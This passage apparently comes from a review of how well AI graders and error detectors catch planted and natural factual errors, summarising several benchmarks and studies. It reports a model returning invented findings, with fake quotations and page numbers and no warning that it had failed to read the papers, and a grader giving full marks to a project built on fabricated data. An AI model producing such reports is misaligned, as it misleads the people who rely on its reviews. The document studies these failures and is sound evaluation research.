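The main part of the benchmark provides clearer evidence on separate scoring. It uses ordinary answers instead of planted errors. For most questions, a grader has to prefer one good answer to three worse ones. Huang and colleagues had language models either give each answer a score or read all of the answers and select the best:

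| Grader | Scoring each answer | Selecting the best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 75% |

The gap is mainly due to ties. A language model that writes a score often gives several answers the same number, and a tie with the good answer counts as a failure. When the model has to pick one answer, ties are impossible, so some of its guesses are right.

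Suppose a grader notices the wrong date in 40% of pairs like the insulin pair and otherwise gives both versions 9 out of 10. Its accuracy would be 40% if it scored the answers separately. If it had to pick the better answer, it would guess correctly in half of the remaining pairs and reach 70% without noticing any more errors. Reading the answers together may also help a grader see what differs, so guessing may not explain all of the improvement in the table.

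A finer scale can reduce ties. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that graders detected slightly more errors on a scale of 1 to 5 than on a scale of 1 to 3. Reward models with a score layer rarely produce ties because their scores have many decimal places. But a gap of 0.01, like the one between the two answers about Schrödinger's cat, is not much more informative than a tie.

### Seven faults in a data science project

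Some of the newest evidence comes from long technical work rather than factual answers. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) took one finished project, a paper and its code, and made seven copies with one planted fault each. Seven models graded the original and every copy three times against a list of 26 criteria. They could see all the files and a record of what happened when the code ran.

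The table shows the average mark for the unchanged project, in percent, and how many points each fault added or removed:

| | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged project | 82 | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | −82 | 0 | −92 | −95 | −98 | −100 | −98 |
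| Model lacks an adjustment that the paper describes | −5 | 0 | −15 | −11 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Wrong main result | 0 | 0 | −5 | −6 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Tests that check nothing | −2 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Wrong source named for the data | +1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −7 |
| Causal claim for a model that shows only an association | +3 | 0 | −6 | −4 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Broken reference to a table | +2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

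Only the fabricated data clearly lowered the average mark. Six graders gave the copy with fabricated data zero, as the instructions required for any project based on generated data. Haiku 4.5 gave 100% to all eight versions, including that one.

The other differences are mostly small compared with the graders' inconsistency. When Alexander had graders mark the same work repeatedly in a larger set of projects, the marks typically differed by 2 points for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and by 3 to 5 for the others. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did react to the missing adjustment, deducting 15 and 11 points. For a wrong main result, probably the closest match to a wrong date in a factual answer, the graders deducted at most 6 points, and three of them deducted nothing.

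These marks may understate what the graders noticed. A fault that affects one of 26 criteria may lower the mark by only a few points even if the grader sees it, just as one wrong claim in an answer with forty claims lowers the score by only 2.5% under partial credit. A grader could also mention the fault in its comments without lowering the mark much. A test of detection should therefore ask the grader to list factual errors, then check whether the list includes the planted one. The experiment also used only one project, so the differences between graders may not hold for other projects.

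### When a grader invents findings

Asking for a list of errors creates another risk. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three faults in each of 150 academic papers. One was a spelling mistake, one reversed the meaning of a word (for example, "robust" became "fragile") and one inserted an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the faults in 60 of the papers:

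| Papers submitted together | Planted faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Three or seven | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Eight | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

For the batches of eight, the model returned complete tables of findings with page numbers, quotations and explanations, but no warning that it had failed to process the papers. Many of the findings were invented, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which resembled the planted absurdities but appeared in none of the papers.

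The figure for single papers is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 19% to 81%. It comes from two papers, and the model found all three faults in one and none in the other. The fall to 2.8% is much too large to be chance, but long input may not be the cause. Parekh and colleagues supplied web addresses instead of the text, so the model may have failed to open the papers. One of the medium batches had nearly as many papers (seven) as each large batch (eight), which makes an access problem more plausible. The study used one model on a free service and ran each condition once.

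In the single papers and smaller batches, the model found 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the reversals and half of the spelling mistakes. With 12 faults of each type, this difference could easily be chance. Still, a test made up mainly of absurd insertions might make a grader look better than a test that used plausible changes such as "January 1923".

The invented findings would have been easy to catch. Parekh and colleagues recommend using a program to check that every quotation in a finding appears in the source. If a critic flagged the insulin answer for dating the injection to "March 1924", a text search would show that the date isn't in the answer. But the search can't determine whether a criticism of something the answer does contain is right. If a critic quoted Thompson's correct age and called it wrong, the finding would pass the check, and only the labels on the correct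 claims would reveal the mistake.

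## Whether training on planted errors carries over to natural ones

A grader that flags every planted "January 1923" may still miss dates that a model gets wrong on its own. When an editor changes one word in a correct answer, the rest of the answer is still correct. For example, it may still say that Thompson was 13 and that the Toronto group published its results in 1922. A grader can therefore learn to find planted errors by looking for the one detail that doesn't fit the others.

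A model that has learned the wrong date would probably get other details wrong to match. It might give Thompson's age as 14, move the publication to later in 1923 and add that the Nobel Prize came in the same year as the first injection. These errors follow from one another, so they are consistent, and they read naturally because the words were likely under the model. A grader trained on single planted errors gets no practice with such text. If the editing left traces, the grader may have learned to detect those instead of false claims.

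### Errors made on request are easier to catch

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared planted and natural errors. In its factuality test, a reward model has to score one accurate answer above three inaccurate ones. Nine language models wrote the answers, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the labels.

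Reward models scored lowest on the test when all the wrong answers came from normal outputs. Malik and colleagues don't report those scores, so the size of the gap is unknown, but they found that scores on the different versions of the test correlated above 0.85. Tests built from errors made on request may therefore rank graders fairly well but overstate how many natural errors each one would catch.

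The instructed models wrote whole answers and could include several errors, so the comparison does not cover minimal pairs. The natural errors may also have been easier to spot than usual. The researchers dropped about 30% of the questions because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed on them, and those probably included many of the subtlest errors.

An earlier warning from machine translation shows that even the ranking can change. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, had professional translators mark invented content in the output of Meta's NLLB translation model, in 18 language directions. They then made the model invent more by weakening its connection to the source sentence, and had the new translations marked in the same way. The scores below are roughly the chance that a detector ranks the worse of two translations as more suspicious, so guessing would give 0.5:

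| Detector | What it measures | Natural errors | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | How likely the model found its own translation | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ALTI | How much the translation draws on the source | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The detectors ranked in the opposite order on induced and natural errors, so anyone who tested only on induced errors would have picked the wrong one. The order stayed reversed when Dale and colleagues compared subsets with equal numbers of each type of error. The reversal probably occurred because the researchers had induced errors by damaging the connection that ALTI measures.

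The problem was smaller for the four detectors that used only the text. Their scores shifted by at most 0.04, while those of the four that used the translation model's internal workings shifted by 0.07 to 0.11. Developers therefore have more reason to distrust artificial errors when they train probes on a model's activations than when they train graders that read only the answer.

### Detectors outside their own kind of data

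In SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane tested detectors on 6,461 human-annotated texts from six tasks, including question answering, summaries, biographies and translation. Four of the detectors show how much the training data matters:

- FAVA, based on Llama 2 7B, learned from passages into which language models had inserted errors.
- PsiloQA, a much smaller model that labels each token, learned from automatically generated data. Its errors come from models that answered questions without a source, and another model marked them.
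- RAGTruth, based on Llama 2 13B, learned from errors that models made when working from supplied text and that people marked.
- LettuceDetect, a token labeller, learned from the same human-marked data as RAGTruth.

The fifth system in the table, GPT-5-mini, had no special training and worked from a prompt. The first column of scores gives the average span F1 over the six tasks. The other two are averages for the two tasks that consist entirely of RAGTruth data and the three that contain none:

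| Detector | All six tasks | Only RAGTruth data | No RAGTruth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.498 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

RAGTruth has the best overall score, but much of that lead comes from tests that resemble its training data. On other data its score halves, leaving it only slightly ahead of FAVA, a smaller model. LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same natural errors as RAGTruth, does no better than FAVA there. Training on natural errors helped little once the type of text changed, so how closely the training texts match the test texts seems to matter at least as much as whether the errors were planted.

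The closest thing to a direct test of FAVA is the set of natural errors its own developers annotated. FAVA scored only 0.235 on it, but no detector scored above 0.327, so these errors were hard for detectors of every kind.

PsiloQA's results depend mostly on how common errors are:

| Test data | Share of words that are wrong | PsiloQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by older systems | 47% | 0.547 | 0.357 |
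| Short answers to open questions | 33% | 0.556 | 0.435 |
| Answers based on a supplied passage | 4% | 0.072 | 0.865 |
| Summaries by newer models | 3% | 0.053 | 0.835 |

The likely cause is that almost all of PsiloQA's training examples contain an error. The model trained on RAGTruth has the opposite bias. It was trained on summaries with few errors and marks too little in older summaries, where errors are common. Huang and Lane conclude that balancing faulty and clean examples is not enough, and that training data should also reflect how often errors occur in use.

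The scoring exaggerates these differences. The researchers average F1 over examples, and a clean text evidently scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. PsiloQA's 0.072 therefore means that it marked something in nearly every clean answer. A detector that rarely marks anything will score well wherever many texts are clean, which may explain part of RAGTruth's 0.865.

GPT-5-mini had the most even results across tasks, and reasoning before answering raised its average from 0.425 to 0.498. Reasoning also raised the score of a small prompted model, Qwen3-4B, on clean texts from 0.13 to 0.67, which still implies that it wrongly marked something in about a third of them. GPT-5-mini entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 errors marked by humans, but another model judged 64% of those to be mistakes in the human labels.

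### Twenty genuine errors in 1,161 peer reviews

The best evidence that planted errors can teach a grader to find natural ones comes from *HalluPeer*. Two experts read 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2024, compared them with the papers, and found 20 with a false statement about the paper. The detectors had learned only from errors that a language model had inserted into reviews for another conference:

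| Grader | Faulty reviews flagged (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Flagged reviews with a genuine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

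The trained Qwen3-32B found every faulty review, but about 13 of every 14 reviews it flagged were false alarms. An editor could use it to narrow 1,161 reviews to 272 and check those by hand. As an automatic filter, it would reject more than a fifth of the sound reviews.

Finding all 20 is weak evidence that training helped, since the untrained model found 19. With so few cases, a perfect score is also compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. The fall in false alarms is better evidence. After training, both Qwen models flagged about a quarter to a third fewer sound reviews without missing more errors, so they didn't just become less willing to flag reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no training on inserted errors, still had a higher J than the trained Qwen3-32B (0.85 compared with 0.78).

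The detector's false alarm rate was 22% on ordinary reviews, compared with about 13% on the constructed test. The second figure is implied by the detector's precision and recall, given that half of the reviews in that test contain inserted errors. One possible reason for the difference is that *HalluPeer* built its data from reviews that agreed with the conference's own summary of the discussion, whereas ordinary reviews are more varied. The detector also sometimes flagged a reviewer for repeating an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

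The genuine errors may have been easy to catch for a detector trained on small edits. In a separate check of 200 flagged passages, experts confirmed 11 errors. One reviewer wrote "phi-3" where the paper used Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimises a quantity it actually maximises. These are isolated slips in text written by people, and they look much like planted errors. If a model made several linked errors about insulin, they might be harder to find.

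The detector's scores also held up when Mistral and Llama models inserted the test errors, but that result doesn't show how well the detector finds natural ones.

A test at Google shows the drop from planted to natural errors in stages. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, had a chatbot summarise supplied arguments for and against some policy. To create an unsupported statement, they deleted one argument from the supplied list and left the answer unchanged, so the answer contained no trace of editing. They trained a classifier on 503 examples that were either error-free or faulty in this artificial way. They then measured how often it gave a faulty answer a higher error score than a clean one:

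| Errors in the test | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Planted | 99.8% |
| Planted, with the supplied arguments reworded | 97.7% |
| Natural, with a whole argument invented | 95.3% |
| Natural, with smaller or less clear errors | 85.1% |

Training carried over well to natural errors of the kind the classifier had been trained on. The classifier did worst on a mixed group that included slight changes of meaning, such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity". These changes most resemble a single wrong detail, but the training data contained no errors that small, and annotators agreed less about them. The lower score may therefore be due more to the errors being small and unclear than to their being natural.

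CriticGPT also fits this pattern, since raters preferred its critiques on natural bugs as well as inserted ones, though by a smaller margin.

### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Planted errors failed more clearly when researchers used them to teach models to correct themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). In a fifth of the worked solutions, a program replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models learned to write the admission and the correction but not the error.

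For multiplication, the planted errors matched the real ones closely. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with errors from each model and ran their error generator 10,000 times at the point where each error occurred. It reproduced 95% to 99% of the errors exactly. Yet the models recognised planted errors far more often than natural ones:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
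|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, training on errors raised the share of correct final answers by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two models and nothing for the third.

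Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context, because a model makes particular errors in particular places. The program put errors at random steps, many of which the model could work out correctly, so it could detect that its result differed from the planted one. The model's natural errors fall on steps it tends to get wrong, so it may get the same wrong result when it repeats the calculation. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error.

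The same thing can happen with facts. Suppose a model has learned 36 of the 40 facts in the insulin answer correctly and the other four wrongly. If an editor falsifies one fact at random, there is a 90% chance that the model has learned the correct version and can detect the change. If the model writes the answer itself, its errors will all be in the four facts it learned wrongly, so it can't detect any of them by checking the answer against what it has learned. A second model that has learned two of those four correctly could catch half of the errors.

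Grading another model's answer is therefore easier for a model than correcting its own, provided that the grader has different knowledge or can look facts up. A grader also only has to flag the error, while a model correcting itself has to replace the step to which it assigned the highest probability with a better one. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%.

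A grader built from the same base model as the policy loses some of this advantage because it may have learned the same wrong facts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model. But they found that reinforcement learning worked much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. Developers may have to choose between a more independent grader and one that trains the policy better. Letting a closely related grader consult documents might avoid this choice.

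### Four ways to narrow the gap

Developers can make planted errors more natural, or use natural errors in training:

| Remedy | What it could improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The graded model inserts the errors | The style of the false text | Reward models still found instructed errors easier than natural ones |
| An editor repairs natural errors to make the clean twin | The choice of facts that are wrong | No direct test in these studies |
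| Training data includes both kinds | The range of errors | One small test with mixed results |
| Developers take error types from real mistakes | The types of planted error | Tested in training, but only on planted errors |

When the graded model inserts the errors, the false text sounds like its own, but the model can deliberately falsify only facts it has learned correctly. Its natural errors are about facts it learned wrongly or never learned. That may be why instructed errors were easier for graders in the comparison by Malik and colleagues, where the same pool of models wrote both kinds of answer. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues also asked language models to insert errors, but the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

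Repairing natural errors solves this problem. An editor takes an answer in which the model gave the wrong date, corrects the date, and pairs the corrected answer with the original. If the model also changed Thompson's age to fit the wrong date, the editor has to correct both, so the pair differs in more than one detail. Because the correct version is now the edited one, a grader could learn to treat signs of editing as evidence that an answer is correct. Making neutral edits to the faulty version would help prevent that.

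Finding the errors takes the most work. In *HalluPeer*, experts read 58 reviews for every faulty one they found. The search would be much shorter with the chatbot that Chang and colleagues studied, because about one in five of its answers contained an error at the more random of two settings.

Chang and colleagues also tried adding 70 examples with natural errors to their 503 training examples. The share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 95.3% to 92.0% for invented arguments but rose from 90.5% to 95.6% for omitted ones. Increasing the training set from 138 to 503 examples, without adding natural errors, had already raised the score for invented arguments from 82.8% to 95.3%. Adding more planted errors may help more than adding a few natural ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

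Iwamoto and colleagues took their error types from 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. About half fixed a wrong word, a third a wrong number, and most of the rest a whole phrase. Some error types were typical of people, such as choosing the wrong character for a name, writing "two tons" for 20,000 tons, or giving a price per barrel instead of per gallon. Only one of 620 false answers from two collections used to study model errors was of these types. Developers should therefore take error types from the writer whose work the grader will check.

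Training on planted errors of the same types as the newspaper's raised the word-level F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 11% to 36%. Iwamoto and colleagues tested the trained models only on planted errors, so it is unclear whether they improved on real ones. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 scored much lower on printed errors than on planted ones, which shows that planting the right types of error doesn't make them as hard to find as real ones. Every printed error had already escaped the reporter and the editors, who had presumably caught the easier ones. The errors left in model answers may also be harder to find if earlier training has already removed many of the easier ones.
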